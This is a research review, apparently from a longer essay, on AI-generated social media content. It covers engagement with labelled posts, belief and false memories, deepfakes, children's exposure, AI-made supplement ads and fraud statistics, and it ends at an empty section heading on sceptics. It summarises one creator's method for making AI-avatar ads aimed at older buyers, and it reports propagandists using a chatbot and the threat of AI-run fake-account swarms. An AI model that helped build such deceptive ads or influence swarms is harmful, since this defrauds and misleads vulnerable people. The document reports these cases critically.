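People often react less warmly to a post when it carries an AI label. Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer (2026), in *AI Content Labeling and User Engagement on Social Media*, showed Instagram profiles to 325 people in one online experiment and 371 in another. The profiles differed only in whether their content was labeled human-created, AI-enhanced or AI-generated. Sørensen, in *AI labels reduce social media engagement*, an article from the researchers' university, reports the results in percentage points of "emotional engagement" but doesn't explain the scale. Engagement with emotional posts, such as an influencer's sunset, fell by about 46 points with the "AI-generated" label and 24 with "AI-enhanced". For informative posts, the drops were 27 and 13 points.

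The effect looks much smaller in a study that included real behaviour on TikTok. Carney, Riveros and Tully ran eight experiments for *Made with AI* (2026) and also analysed engagement on TikTok after it introduced its AI disclosure policy. According to a newsletter summary, Science Says' *"Made with AI" gets lower engagement*, the TikTok data covered 1,135,817 posts from 8,650 accounts, and the loss was 7% to 8% of likes.

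The two results may differ because people are more likely to notice a label in an experiment than in a feed. Wessel told Sørensen that, by Meta's own figures, only around 0.006% of users engaged with its AI labels. More users may have noticed a label, since people can read one without tapping on it. The TikTok figures also don't come from random assignment. Creators may use AI for the posts they care about least, and those posts might have got fewer likes anyway.

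Carney and his co-authors traced the drop to viewers feeling less connected to the creator, partly because they assumed the creator had made less effort. The drop was smaller when disclosures signalled more effort. If this explanation is right, labels should matter less for slop than for influencers, since few people feel close to an anonymous slop channel. Science Says also cautions that the effect might not apply to accounts that people already expect to use AI.

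Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, found that labels that only disclosed the use of AI had almost no effect on engagement. They showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images and asked how likely they were to share, like or comment on them. Most of the images showed public figures and events, so viewers may have had little connection with the poster for a label to weaken. *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), a smaller experiment with 105 participants, found that making labels more detailed didn't change engagement either. It compared detailed labels with simpler ones, so it doesn't show whether having a label matters.

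When people don't know that AI made something, they can like it as much as human work or more. In *Perceptions of AI-generated profile pictures* (2026), 817 US adults rated headshots that were either AI-generated or taken by a professional photographer, with or without a disclosure that AI had made them. They rated the AI-generated pictures higher in quality than professional photos of the same people, but disclosure lowered the ratings.

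Viewers may also assume that a human made anything they enjoy. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that, without labels, people tended to credit the artworks they liked to humans, whether or not a human had made them. The study can't show whether liking a picture makes people think a human made it or the other way round. Either way, it suggests that someone can enjoy AI-generated videos every day and sincerely say they dislike them. But the study's AI-generated pictures had no obvious defects, so the result may not extend to slop with fused bodies and misspelled signs.

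The result for AI was less favourable in text discussions. For *The impact of generative AI on social media* (2026), Møller, Romero and colleagues recruited a representative sample of 680 US participants and put them in groups of five on a simulated social network. The groups discussed cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups wrote unaided, while others had one of four AI tools: a chatbot, conversation starters, feedback on drafts or suggested replies.

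All four tools led people to write longer comments but also increased the number of dislikes. Participants rated comments as less informative and lower in quality in the groups with the chatbot or the conversation starters, and no tool led to better ratings than in the groups without AI. The researchers also report that comment quality fell after AI was used in a thread, even among people who weren't using it.

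Part of this could come from participants suspecting that others were using AI. Those in the AI groups thought that 38% to 44% of the others were using it, compared with 14% in the groups without AI. Yet only 13% to 16% of comments in the chatbot groups directly overlapped with the chatbot's text. About 125 people used each tool, but they were in only about 25 groups, and members of a group all reacted to the same comments, so the effective sample is smaller than 125. Møller and colleagues also studied people writing with AI's help, so their experiment resembles LinkedIn more than a feed of mass-produced videos.

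Rijsbosch and colleagues point out in their labelling audit that if labels reduce engagement, creators have a reason to leave them off. Labelled posts may therefore come disproportionately from creators who have less to lose from disclosure or whom the platform caught not disclosing.

### How labels affect belief in true and false claims

Researchers usually report belief changes in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers vary. By convention, a change of 0.2 SD is small and one of 0.8 SD is large.

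Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels using images from real posts that journalists or fact-checkers had flagged as misleading, so lower belief in the posts' claims was an improvement. In their first experiment, with 3,223 people, an "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 SD, enough to move a person from the middle of the unlabelled group to about the 44th percentile. In the second, with 4,356 people, a label that also warned that the image could mislead lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

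In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) asked 1,354 people in the US and EU to judge posts that combined true or false claims with AI-generated or human-made images. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels, and a third saw labels that were sometimes wrong.

Participants treated the label as a sign that the claim was false. This helped a little with false claims that had AI-generated images, which people judged correctly 84.9% of the time with a label and 82.1% without one. But people in the groups with labels were worse at recognising true claims with AI-generated images, and more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. Overall, their ability to tell true claims from false ones was slightly lower, by about 0.05 standard deviations.

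Other experiments have also found a drop in belief in true claims. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments, with 11,044 people in total, in which labels on AI-generated images made people less willing to believe or share political news posts even when the claims were true. Lin and Zhang tested science posts on 433 people and found that disclosing AI use lowered the credibility of correct posts and raised that of false ones. The increase for false posts conflicts with the image experiments, which found that labels reduced belief in false claims. This may be partly because Lin and Zhang tested text rather than images.

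Labeling a post as AI-generated doesn't always change what people think about its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) tested labels on a national sample of 3,861 people in the UK. Labeling a news article about a proposed policy made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but didn't change support for the policy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), labels didn't significantly change how persuasive policy messages were, even though nearly 95% of participants believed the labels.

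Much slop, such as a video of a cat buying a ring, makes no claim that viewers need to assess, so these effects don't matter for it. They matter more for health and history, where Kapwing found a lot of slop on TikTok. A label on a health video could protect some viewers from a false cure but lead others to dismiss sound advice.

### False memories and the influence of known fakes

AI-edited images can change what people remember of a scene they have already seen. In *Synthetic Human Memories* (2024), participants looked at a set of images and later saw either the same images or AI-altered versions. The researchers then counted how many false memories each participant reported, out of a possible 12.

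| What participants saw later | Average false memories |
|---|---|
| The same images | 2.3 |
| AI-generated videos made from the same images | 2.8 |
| AI-edited images | 3.8 |
| AI-generated videos made from the edited images | 4.6 |

The last group reported about twice as many false memories as the first. The difference, roughly 1.2 standard deviations, is one of the largest effects in any of these experiments. People who saw edited images were also more confident in their false memories. Most slop doesn't alter something the viewer has already seen, so the result is more relevant to doctored footage of a real event, such as a flood that the viewer watched on the news the day before.

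Deepfake videos can also influence people who know they are fake. In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) report three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, the video showed a fictional local official appearing to admit on hidden camera that he had taken a bribe. In the third, it showed a fictional vegan influencer confessing to eating meat. Before the video, some participants read a general warning that deepfakes exist, and others read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake.

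The table gives the share of participants who judged the person guilty and cited the video as a reason, in the two experiments that included both real and fake versions of it.

| Video | No warning | General warning | Specific warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official, deepfake | 87% | 63% | 47% |
| Official, real recording | 90% | 82% | 66% |
| Influencer, deepfake | 88% | not tested | 56% |
| Influencer, real recording | 83% | not tested | 79% |

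The specific warning reduced the deepfakes' influence a lot, but about half of the participants still relied on them. Only 10% judged the official guilty based on a control version in which background noise covered the confession. Among participants who received a warning and agreed that the video was fake, 45% to 54% still relied on it, so disbelief in the warning can explain at most part of the video's influence.

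The invented stories may have exaggerated this effect. Participants knew only what the researchers showed them about the official, so some may have treated the confession as part of the plot. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule out explanations like this. In real life, someone who learns that a video is fake can also look for other evidence.

A later study, *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, used a deepfake of a supposed witness accusing someone else of a crime. Giving participants reasons to doubt the witness didn't make the deepfake warning more effective.

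Slop could also make false claims more believable by repeating them. The label experiments don't test this, because they measured reactions to individual posts in a single session. A user's feed may contain dozens of AI-generated videos making the same false claim about a home remedy, so an experiment that varied the number of repeats would be useful.

### Doubts about real footage

Deepfakes might do more damage by making people distrust real videos than by fooling them. *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* describes two ways this could happen. People who know how convincing deepfakes are may trust all online videos less, and someone caught on camera may dismiss a genuine recording as a deepfake, an advantage known as the "liar's dividend".

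Clark and Lewandowsky's results provide some support for both. When they falsely described the real recording of the official as a deepfake, the share of participants who judged him guilty because of it fell from 90% to 66%. The same false claim lowered the share for the influencer only from 83% to 79%. A liar might therefore benefit from calling a real recording a deepfake, but how much seems to depend on the case.

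The general warning also made people more cautious about the real recording of the official. On a scale from −3 to 3, their average rating of his guilt dropped from 2.2 to 1.5, or 0.60 SD, although they were no more likely to think the video was fake. Each group had only 39 people, so the true effect could be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.05 SD. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against general warnings for this reason.

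Labeling some posts as AI-generated seems to make the unlabeled posts around them look more authentic. Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?* (2026), showed 877 Instagram users in Germany 12 posts, half with real photographs and half with AI-generated or AI-altered images. In two of the three groups, three of the six AI images had labels. The labels made those images seem less authentic by about 0.27 SD and made unlabeled images seem more authentic by about a fifth as much. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found a similar effect. People probably infer that an unlabeled image has passed some kind of check.

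Labelling some content makes unlabelled content seem more authentic, which is good for real photographs but bad for fakes that the platform has missed. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on 33% of deepfakes in their risk-related searches. If labelled deepfakes lose 0.27 SD of perceived authenticity and the rest gain 0.05 SD, deepfakes lose about 0.05 SD on average. On these figures, partial labelling does slightly more good than harm, provided that people notice the labels as reliably as they do in an experiment.

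Wang and colleagues found that their label made people doubt the article that carried it but didn't make them more worried about online misinformation in general.

All of these experiments tested the effects of warnings and labels, not the effects of seeing fakes. Researchers could test whether slop itself makes people doubt real footage by showing one group a feed with many obvious fakes and another group a feed with none, then asking both to judge the same real videos. A single session might not be enough, because this distrust could take months to develop.

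### Attention and mood

People seem to move their eyes in much the same way when watching AI-generated and real videos. For *How do people watch AI-generated videos of physical scenes?* (2026), Shi, Jiang and colleagues tracked the gaze of 40 adults as they watched five-second clips of subjects such as wildlife, sports and physics demonstrations. The researchers used Google's Veo 3.1 to make an AI-generated version of each of 40 real clips. Each participant saw only one version of each scene. Participants watched 20 clips normally and described what happened, then watched another 20 and judged whether AI had made them.

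People's gaze hardly differed between real and AI-generated clips in either task. It varied more with what they believed about a clip. During the second task, they looked at more points in the AI-generated clips they judged to be real than in those they recognised as AI. Belief may not have caused this difference, since people who searched a clip widely and found nothing wrong may have concluded that it was real.

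When people looked for signs of AI, their gaze jumped further across the AI-generated clips and rested on each point for less time than during normal viewing. If slop makes people suspicious of everything, they may pay less attention to what a video is about. But everyone watched normally first, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the difference.

Participants correctly classified 66% of the clips. They mistook about a third of the AI-generated clips for real ones and about a third of the real clips for AI-generated ones. Mistaking real clips for fakes shows that people can easily doubt real footage when asked to look for fakes, although these participants had little to judge by in five seconds.

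A study of faces had broadly similar results. In *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation*, Mitrevska, Donat and colleagues (2026) recorded the brain activity of 30 people looking at real and AI-generated faces. Some faces had no label, and the rest had a label attributing them to AI or to a human, sometimes wrongly. The brain responses measured were the same for real and AI-generated faces, but they changed when a label was present or contradicted the face's true origin. A signal linked to emotional engagement didn't change in any condition. However, looking at a series of portraits is a poor test of mood, and none of the experiments described here measured how people felt after viewing slop for a long time.

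There is more research on short videos in general. *Association Between Short-Form Video Use and Mental Health* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the latest meta-analysis, which combines the results of earlier studies. Those studies are mostly correlational and aren't about AI-generated content. If heavy viewers have worse mental health, the videos may be harming them, but people who are already lonely or anxious may also watch more. Poor sleep or unemployment could also lead to both heavy viewing and worse mental health.

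Most proposed explanations for how short videos might harm attention apply to both human-made and AI-generated ones. *The Influence of Short-Video Usage on Prospective Memory*, for example, suggests that frequent switching between clips makes it harder to sustain the attention people need to remember to do something later. A feed of human-made clips involves just as much switching as a feed of AI-generated ones. In *Taming the endless scroll?*, Ebster, Lauerer and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on people aged 25 and under, covering the short-video interface and its relationship to attention, memory and wellbeing, but that interface is the same for both kinds of video.

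### The missing comparison

Nobody seems to have published a trial that assigned some viewers to AI-generated videos and others to human-made videos of the same format and quality, then followed both groups for weeks. Without such a trial, researchers can't easily tell whether slop is worse for people than other short videos, because people who see more of one usually see more of the other.

Suppose each daily hour of short videos lowers a person's score on a 100-point wellbeing test by two points, whether or not the videos were made with AI. If the people who see the most slop watch for three hours a day, and those who see the least watch for one, the first group will score four points lower. A survey would show that people who see a lot of slop are less happy, even though the whole difference came from time spent watching.

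Adjusting for viewing time would help, but people with a lot of slop in their feeds may still differ in age, mood or interests from people with little, because the amount depends partly on what they have watched before. Random assignment would remove those differences.

The choice of comparison also matters, because slop differs from other videos in both quality and origin.

| One group watches | The other group watches | What a difference would show |
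|---|---|---|
| AI slop | Human-made videos of equally low quality | The effect of AI origin |
| AI slop | Good AI-generated videos | The effect of low quality |
| AI slop | Good human-made videos | Both effects combined |
| Short videos of any kind | No short videos | The effect of short videos in general |

The results on labels and belief suggest that AI origin alone might have little effect on viewers who don't know about it. Slop could still harm them by being false or dull, or by crowding out something better. AI would then matter mainly because it makes such videos cheap enough to produce in bulk. The harm would depend on what the slop replaced. Viewers would lose something if it replaced a good documentary, but may be little affected if it replaced human-made brainrot.

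Researchers can match AI-generated videos with similar human-made ones. For *Sure Enough to Share?* (2026), a study of confidence and willingness to share, researchers made AI-generated videos on health, environmental and entertainment topics and found human-made videos of similar scenes. They tested 58 candidates on 100 people and kept 21 pairs. A trial lasting weeks would need far more. A participant who watched 100 videos a day for four weeks would see 560 test videos if these made up a fifth of the feed.

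It would also need many participants. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two equal groups, using the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, the number of people in each group must be about

$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2}$$

Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD would require about 390 people per group, and detecting an effect of 0.1 SD would require about 1,570. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the large experiment that reordered people's feeds, only 55% of those who installed the extension kept it for at least a week. At that rate, a two-group trial would have to recruit about 5,700 people to detect an effect of 0.1 SD, and more if others dropped out later.

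Researchers would also have to decide whether to fix the viewing time. If both groups watched for 30 minutes a day, any difference between them would come from the videos themselves. But slop might do harm mainly by keeping people watching for longer, and a fixed-time trial would miss that. Letting people watch as much as they liked would capture the effect of the extra time, but mix it with the effect of the videos. A trial that included both versions could separate the two effects.

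Platforms could test the effects of removing AI-generated videos more easily than anyone else, because most people watch short videos in phone apps that outside researchers can't alter. If Snapchat, for example, stopped recommending wholly AI-generated videos to a random half of its users before the rest, it could compare how long each half watched and survey both on their mood and their trust in real footage.

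## Children, older users and people targeted by scams

AI slop could badly harm a few people while hardly affecting the typical user, and a study of ordinary users could easily miss that harm. If a scam video cheats one in 10,000 of its million viewers, it has 100 victims, but a random sample of 1,000 viewers would have about a 90% chance of including none of them. Experiments on AI-generated posts have also mostly tested adults. The evidence on children, older people and scam victims consists mainly of content audits, individual cases and official complaint figures.

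### How much slop children see

Kapwing counted videos under popular TikTok hashtags and found that 1,147 of the 2,000 in the children's category (57.4%) were slop. Under #cartoonkids, 97 of 100 videos were slop. Slop made up about a third or more of the videos under nearly all the children's hashtags, but only about one in ten under #babytok.

These figures are for hashtag pages, not children's feeds. A hashtag page collects videos whose makers put that tag in the caption, and a child may never open one. Hashtag pages may also contain more slop than feeds do, because slop makers can put popular children's tags on every video they post. Kapwing describes a counting lesson with Sesame Street characters in which the numbers don't match the cookies, and the video's caption contains dozens of search terms. The figures also depend on which hashtags were chosen. A category made up of tags like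 #babytok would have had a far smaller share of slop than one made up of tags like #cartoonkids.

Kapwing introduces its report by saying that nearly 60% of TikToks "served to new users and children" are slop, although it didn't test a child's account. Its count shows that anyone who looks for children's videos through the hashtags it checked will find a lot of slop, but not how many children search this way.

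TikTok's standard app is for people aged 13 and over, so very young children are more likely to see slop on YouTube. According to Pew Research Center figures in The Express Tribune, 60% of US parents with a child under two say the child watches YouTube, and a third say it does so daily.

In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child's YouTube feed*, Lajka describes a New York Times investigation from February 2026 that tested what YouTube recommends to children. Reporters used a private browser to watch videos from popular children's channels, such as CoComelon and Bluey, then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. They reviewed more than 1,000 videos over several weeks. In one session, after a CoComelon video of "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the recommended videos appeared to contain AI-generated visuals.

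The 40% figure comes from a single session, and Lajka gives no rate for the other sessions or for all 1,000 videos. If the reporters saw 50 videos in that session, the margin of error from chance alone would be about 14 percentage points. They also used a private browser, which has no viewing history, so the test is closer to a new account's feed than to a family's. People now quote the figure as if it were typical. At a July 2026 panel, *Behind the Screen*, Rachel Franz of the campaign group Fairplay said that 40% of the videos YouTube recommended after popular preschool shows contained AI-generated content.

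The investigation also found AI-generated videos on YouTube Kids, an app that is supposed to be safer for children. YouTube removed three realistic examples from the app after the reporters sent them. It also stopped five channels from earning advertising money and blocked them from YouTube Kids. Some AI-generated videos therefore get past YouTube's controls, but their share of viewing on the app is unknown. Counting AI labels wouldn't measure that share, because YouTube doesn't require creators to label animated AI videos for children.

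Better evidence could come from records of what children have watched. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, asks parents of toddlers to send her team links to the YouTube videos their children have seen, and the team rates each video's quality. According to the transcript of Brookings' panel *Behind the Screen* (2026), she said that nonsensical AI-generated videos had begun to appear among them, but she didn't say how many.

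Some children may also be more exposed than others. Radesky has found that children from lower-income families, and those with Black or Hispanic parents, are more likely to watch YouTube regularly and watch it for longer each day. In a paper she had not yet submitted as of July, the average quality of what children watched was lowest in Black families, slightly higher in Hispanic families and highest in white families. She attributes much of this to the algorithm's recommendations rather than parents' choices. She expects children in lower-income families also see more AI-generated video, but her team hasn't checked.

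### Effects on learning and behaviour

Nobody seems to have published a test of what children learn from AI-generated videos, or of how they behave after watching them. Child-development experts have instead based their predictions on what they know about young children's attention. Rachel Barr, a developmental psychologist at Georgetown University, told Lajka that a realistic video of a giraffe diving into a pool forces a young child to reconcile things that don't belong together. She thinks it won't help the child learn about swimming, giraffes or the letter G. Her colleague McCall Booth suggests that children who get used to such scenes may find it harder to recognise fakes later.

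These predictions are plausible, and researchers could test them fairly easily. They could show some four-year-olds an AI-generated counting lesson that contains mistakes and others a human-made lesson of the same length, then ask both groups to count objects. Showing a third group an AI-generated lesson without mistakes would help separate the effect of the errors from the effect of AI generation. The researchers would need to correct anything false the children had been taught.

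Paediatric bodies are already warning parents about these videos, without waiting for such studies. Lajka reports that the American Academy of Pediatrics advises parents of young children to avoid AI-generated or highly sensationalised videos, and cautions against short videos in general. Michelle Ponti, who chairs the Canadian Paediatric Society's digital health task force, says in Movieguide's *Watch Out for AI Children's Videos*, "It's garbage and young children cannot learn from garbage." In April 2026, 135 organisations and around 100 experts signed a letter to YouTube asserting that slop "harms children's development by distorting their sense of reality", Courthouse News reports.

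The letter's claims of harm rest on expert opinion rather than measured effects, though it presents them as established. There are also fewer independent opinions than the news coverage suggests. Radesky spoke to the New York Times, joined the Brookings panel and signed the letter, according to Fairplay, which organised it. Dana Suskind, a professor of surgery and paediatrics at the University of Chicago, appears in Kapwing's report, LA School Report and Fairplay's announcement of the letter. She calls such videos "toddler AI misinformation at an industrial scale". The advice to parents is still reasonable, because a child loses almost nothing by missing a bad video.

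The closest evidence of harm to children comes from research on the quality of children's media in general. Radesky told the panel that high-quality educational media is correlated with better language, and low-quality media with more sleep and behavioural problems. The media may not be the cause. She explained that parents often turn to YouTube when they are exhausted, working long hours or without childcare, and that those pressures could affect a child's sleep and behaviour.

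That research also concerns quality rather than AI, and children were watching poor-quality videos on YouTube before AI-generated video became common. Mostafavi's *Children often exposed to problematic clickbait during YouTube searches* describes an earlier study in which Radesky and her colleagues searched for subjects popular with children, such as Minecraft. Many of the 2,880 recommended thumbnails they collected contained clickbait such as violent or frightening images. Michigan Medicine's *Young Kids' YouTube Viewing Dominated by Consumerism, Ads* reports that consumerism and advertising dominated the children's viewing histories her team examined. Radesky complained at the time that the algorithm buried the good videos.

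A child probably loses more when slop replaces *Daniel Tiger's Neighborhood*, a show made with child-development experts, than when it replaces videos of strangers unwrapping toys. Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI-generated videos for children full-time, told the New York Times that children's television also relies heavily on visual effects.

David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive on the Brookings panel, said it matters whether someone designed a video around children's development, not whether they used AI. If he is right, banning AI-generated videos from YouTube Kids, as Fairplay demands, would remove a lot of slop but also any good videos made with AI, and it would leave up bad videos made by people.

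Some AI-generated children's videos might cause physical harm. Carla Engelbrecht, who has worked on digital products for Sesame Street and PBS Kids, has collected many that show behaviour she fears children will copy. One well-documented case of a child being injured while copying a video would be stronger evidence of harm than any number of such videos.

Software may make these videos easier to find. *Child-Oriented AIGC Video Risk Reviewing* (2026) presents a method for classifying videos with AI and a collection of videos from real platforms, sorted into six broad risk categories and 26 narrower ones. Researchers could use a method like this to count risky videos in children's viewing histories. But the labels only describe the videos, so they can't show how watching them affected a child.

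### Violent fruit and vegetable videos

In 2026, AI-generated soap operas about fruit and vegetables with human bodies and love lives became popular on TikTok. *Fruit, Vegetable, and Brain Rot* (Pugnana, 2026) describes versions with bright colours and Pixar-like animation in which the characters torture and dismember each other. In one, a carrot kills a potato with a saw, in the style of a drug cartel's execution video.

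Other videos imitate extremist propaganda. In one, a "Carrot Khalifah" promises his army that the Carrot State will rise again, a play on an Islamic State slogan. The post includes hashtags that the group's supporters use. Another account combined violent vegetable videos with references to Atomwaffen Division, a neo-Nazi terrorist organisation. Pugnana suggests the cute style may help such videos get past TikTok's rules against extreme violence. She argues that the videos make cruelty seem normal and could lead young viewers towards extremist communities.

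The examples show that these videos were on TikTok and that at least some of their makers knew extremist material well. Pugnana found them by monitoring the platform and doesn't report how many there were, how many views they had or how old the viewers were. She also didn't track whether viewers' attitudes changed.

The comments don't show that the videos radicalised anyone, either. Some commenters recognised the references, and one joked that the AI had learnt from the cartel, but they must already have known about the original material. A child who had never seen Islamic State propaganda would just see a carrot blowing up a potato. That could be upsetting, but it is unlikely to recruit them unless someone in the comments explains where the material comes from. Pugnana reports that users sometimes do this, which makes the comments a more plausible route to extremism than the videos alone.

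### AI-generated images on Facebook

The main early evidence that slop misleads people comes from Facebook. In *How spammers and scammers leverage AI-generated images on Facebook for audience growth*, DiResta and Goldstein (2024) studied 125 pages (120 in their March 2024 draft) that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The median page had 81,000 followers.

Many pages started with an existing audience. Fifty had changed their names, often from names about an unrelated subject, and some pages were stolen. One stolen page had belonged to a band and had about 9,400 followers. Hackers took it over in December 2023, renamed it "Life Nature" and began posting AI-generated images. It gained about 300,000 followers within roughly a week. DiResta and Goldstein consider such jumps suspicious because pages can use fake followers to look more credible.

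The pages then posted images designed to attract comments. Captions such as "This is my first cake" or "Made it with my own hands" accompanied pictures of people and objects that didn't exist. Facebook recommended some of these posts to users who didn't follow the pages, and an AI-generated image of a kitchen got 40 million views. Spam pages used the first comment to link to a website full of ads. Scam pages implied that the objects in their pictures were for sale. Accounts that appeared to be fake then approached commenters, offering to sell them the products or asking for personal information.

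Many commenters seemed to believe the images were real, and some congratulated an AI-generated child on an AI-generated painting. Others warned that the images were fake. These comments can't show what share of viewers believed the images, because most people who see a post don't comment. The kitchen image, for example, had 1.9 million interactions, or one for every 21 views. Some of the praise may also have come from fake accounts.

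DiResta and Goldstein didn't record the commenters' ages, so their study can't show whether older people are more likely to fall for such images. They also didn't count how many people lost money. The pages weren't a representative sample, because the researchers found them through repeated captions, tips from other users and their own feeds. Goldstein told NPR that there was no clear financial motive behind many of the pages, and he suspected that most of those were run simply to get engagement.

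The same NPR story, Michigan Public's *AI-generated spam is starting to fill social media. Here's why*, reports that Katrina McVay of Grand Rapids, Michigan, had to talk her mother out of buying woodwork and home decor that didn't exist. Cases like this may be common, but people don't file complaints about purchases they didn't make.

### AI-generated doctors and recalled supplements

More recent cases involve video ads for health products. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, published in July 2026, describes how people earned commissions on TikTok Shop by using AI-generated characters to sell Rosabella supplements.

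Harry Chang, a video maker from New Zealand, explained in YouTube tutorials how he made an ad for a supplement. He copied a script from another account, changed it to present the supplement as a traditional remedy little known in America, and used AI tools to create two women and a voice. The ad, about a "Nigerian secret" for a clean liver, had 1.3 million views. Chang said it earned him $67,420, although people who teach money-making methods have a reason to exaggerate. He prefers older-looking characters because he thinks older buyers find them credible, and he advises anyone selling to a 50-year-old to "make your avatar 50 years old".

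In February 2026, the supplement company Humann sued its rival Ambrosia Brands, the company behind Rosabella, alleging that Ambrosia coached creators in a private group chat to make hundreds of videos, many with AI-generated "doctors" who made unfounded claims about beetroot products. Ambrosia replies that Humann has not plausibly shown that Ambrosia caused creators to make the videos. Rosabella had earlier told 404 Media that it didn't use AI-generated accounts for promotion. But its founder gave Chang a Rolex at an event for creators, and one of its job listings asked for someone to make ten AI videos a day.

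Rosabella products have also made people ill. The CDC's *Investigation Update* (2026), from the US public health agency, links the brand's moringa capsules to ten cases of Salmonella in eight states. The patients were aged 61 to 78. Three went to hospital and none died, but the bacteria resisted the antibiotics doctors usually recommend. The CDC believes the true number was much higher. Ambrosia recalled the affected capsules on February 13.

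The evidence doesn't support counting these illnesses as injuries from AI slop. Contamination made the patients ill, and the capsules would have been just as dangerous with honest ads. Ambrosia Brands recalled only moringa capsules, whereas Humann's lawsuit concerns beetroot products. Washington State Department of Health's *2026 Extensively Drug-Resistant Salmonella Multistate Outbreak linked to Moringa Powder Capsules* (2026) lists TikTok Shop as a seller of the capsules, along with Amazon, eBay, Shein and the company's website. In its update, the CDC doesn't say where the patients bought them or whether they had seen an AI-generated ad. The patients' ages fit a brand that appeals to older customers, but doctors are also more likely to detect Salmonella in older people, who tend to get sicker from it.

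The case shows that people made many AI-generated health ads, aimed some at older buyers and attracted millions of views. The more likely harms are wasted money and delayed treatment, as in the Reddit user's account of parents who gave up prescribed medicine. No study seems to have counted how often either happens.

Similar scams existed before generative AI. In 2021, Media Matters found accounts that sold weight-loss supplements by editing the products into real people's before-and-after videos, sometimes with stock photos of doctors. With AI, sellers no longer need to find suitable footage, and they can choose a character's age, ethnicity and accent to match the intended buyer.

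### Money lost to scams that use AI

The best official figures on AI and fraud come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, which first counted complaints involving AI in 2025. The table uses data from its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

| Age of person complaining | AI-related complaints | Share of the group's complaints | AI-related losses | Share of the group's losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
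| 17 or under | 355 | 2.7% | $0.13 million | 1.0% |
| 60 or over | 3,143 | 1.6% | $352 million | 4.5% |
| All ages | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893 million | 4.3% |

People aged 60 or over made 14% of the AI-related complaints and 20% of all complaints, so they were less likely than others to report that AI was involved. When they did, their average loss was about $112,000, four times the average for everyone else. But older people also lose more in scams without AI. They accounted for 39% of AI-related losses and 37% of all losses, which gives little reason to think that AI scams harm them much more than other scams do.

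These figures probably leave out many cases, because victims often don't know that a scammer used AI. The FBI makes this point about investment fraud, where victims linked $632 million of more than $8 billion in losses to AI. Some people may also have blamed AI when the scammer didn't use it.

Even a perfect count of AI-related fraud would be a poor measure of harm from slop, because it would include scams that don't involve a social media feed. Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses, and the FBI says these scammers often use AI to write thousands of private conversations. They also use fake videos of celebrities and chief executives, some of which appear on social media, but the FBI doesn't say how much money people lost after seeing one. Other scammers clone a relative's voice for a phone call.

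The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) records where scams begin. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to scams that started on social media, according to The Next Web's *Social media scams cost Americans $2.1 billion in 2025*. More than half of this, $1.1 billion, went to investment scams. The FTC says people in every age group under 80 reported losing more to scams that began on social media than to those that began any other way, and that Facebook accounted for the largest losses of any platform. These figures don't separate scams that used AI from those that didn't.

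Fraud losses reported by people aged 60 and over rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, according to another FTC report. AI may have contributed to the increase, but the total covers all types of fraud, including phone scams.

The FBI's figures identify scams that involved AI and the FTC's identify those that involved social media, but neither set shows how many AI scams began in a feed. Combining them wouldn't help, because the agencies collect separate complaints and some victims report to both. No official figure therefore shows how much money people lose because of AI-generated posts. Adding a question to the complaint forms would only partly solve the problem, since many victims couldn't answer it. Platforms could do better if they kept copies of the ads that led to complaints and checked them for signs of AI.

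## Whether AI-generated content manipulates opinion on a mass scale

Swinging an election requires persuading far more people than running a profitable scam does. AI can be very persuasive in conversation, but there is little evidence so far that AI-generated posts and videos are changing public opinion on a large scale. Small changes would be almost impossible to detect.

### The case for concern

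The simplest worry is about volume, because AI can now do much of the work that propagandists used to need people for, such as writing posts, translating them and running fake accounts, at almost no cost. Weedon and colleagues argue that cheap content can overwhelm people's attention and the institutions that filter information for them. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) describes Iranian state propagandists using Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to draft the doctrine for their influence campaigns, and a former editor at the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova using it to produce articles in bulk.

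AI could also make each message more effective. It can offer a nurse one argument for a policy and a farmer another, or repeat a false claim in hundreds of different wordings, so that the claim becomes familiar without looking like spam. It can also produce fake video or audio of politicians. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) covers 112 cases, 58 of which misrepresented the actions or views of prominent politicians, usually through such fakes.

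A more recent worry is coordinated fake accounts. *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy*, by Schroeder, Kunst and colleagues, published in Science in January 2026, warns of large groups of AI-run accounts that keep consistent personalities, join online communities and adjust their messages to what works. Such accounts could influence people without good arguments by making it falsely appear that everyone around them already agrees. Older fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting identical text, which AI-run accounts don't need to do.

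### Why sceptics doubt it

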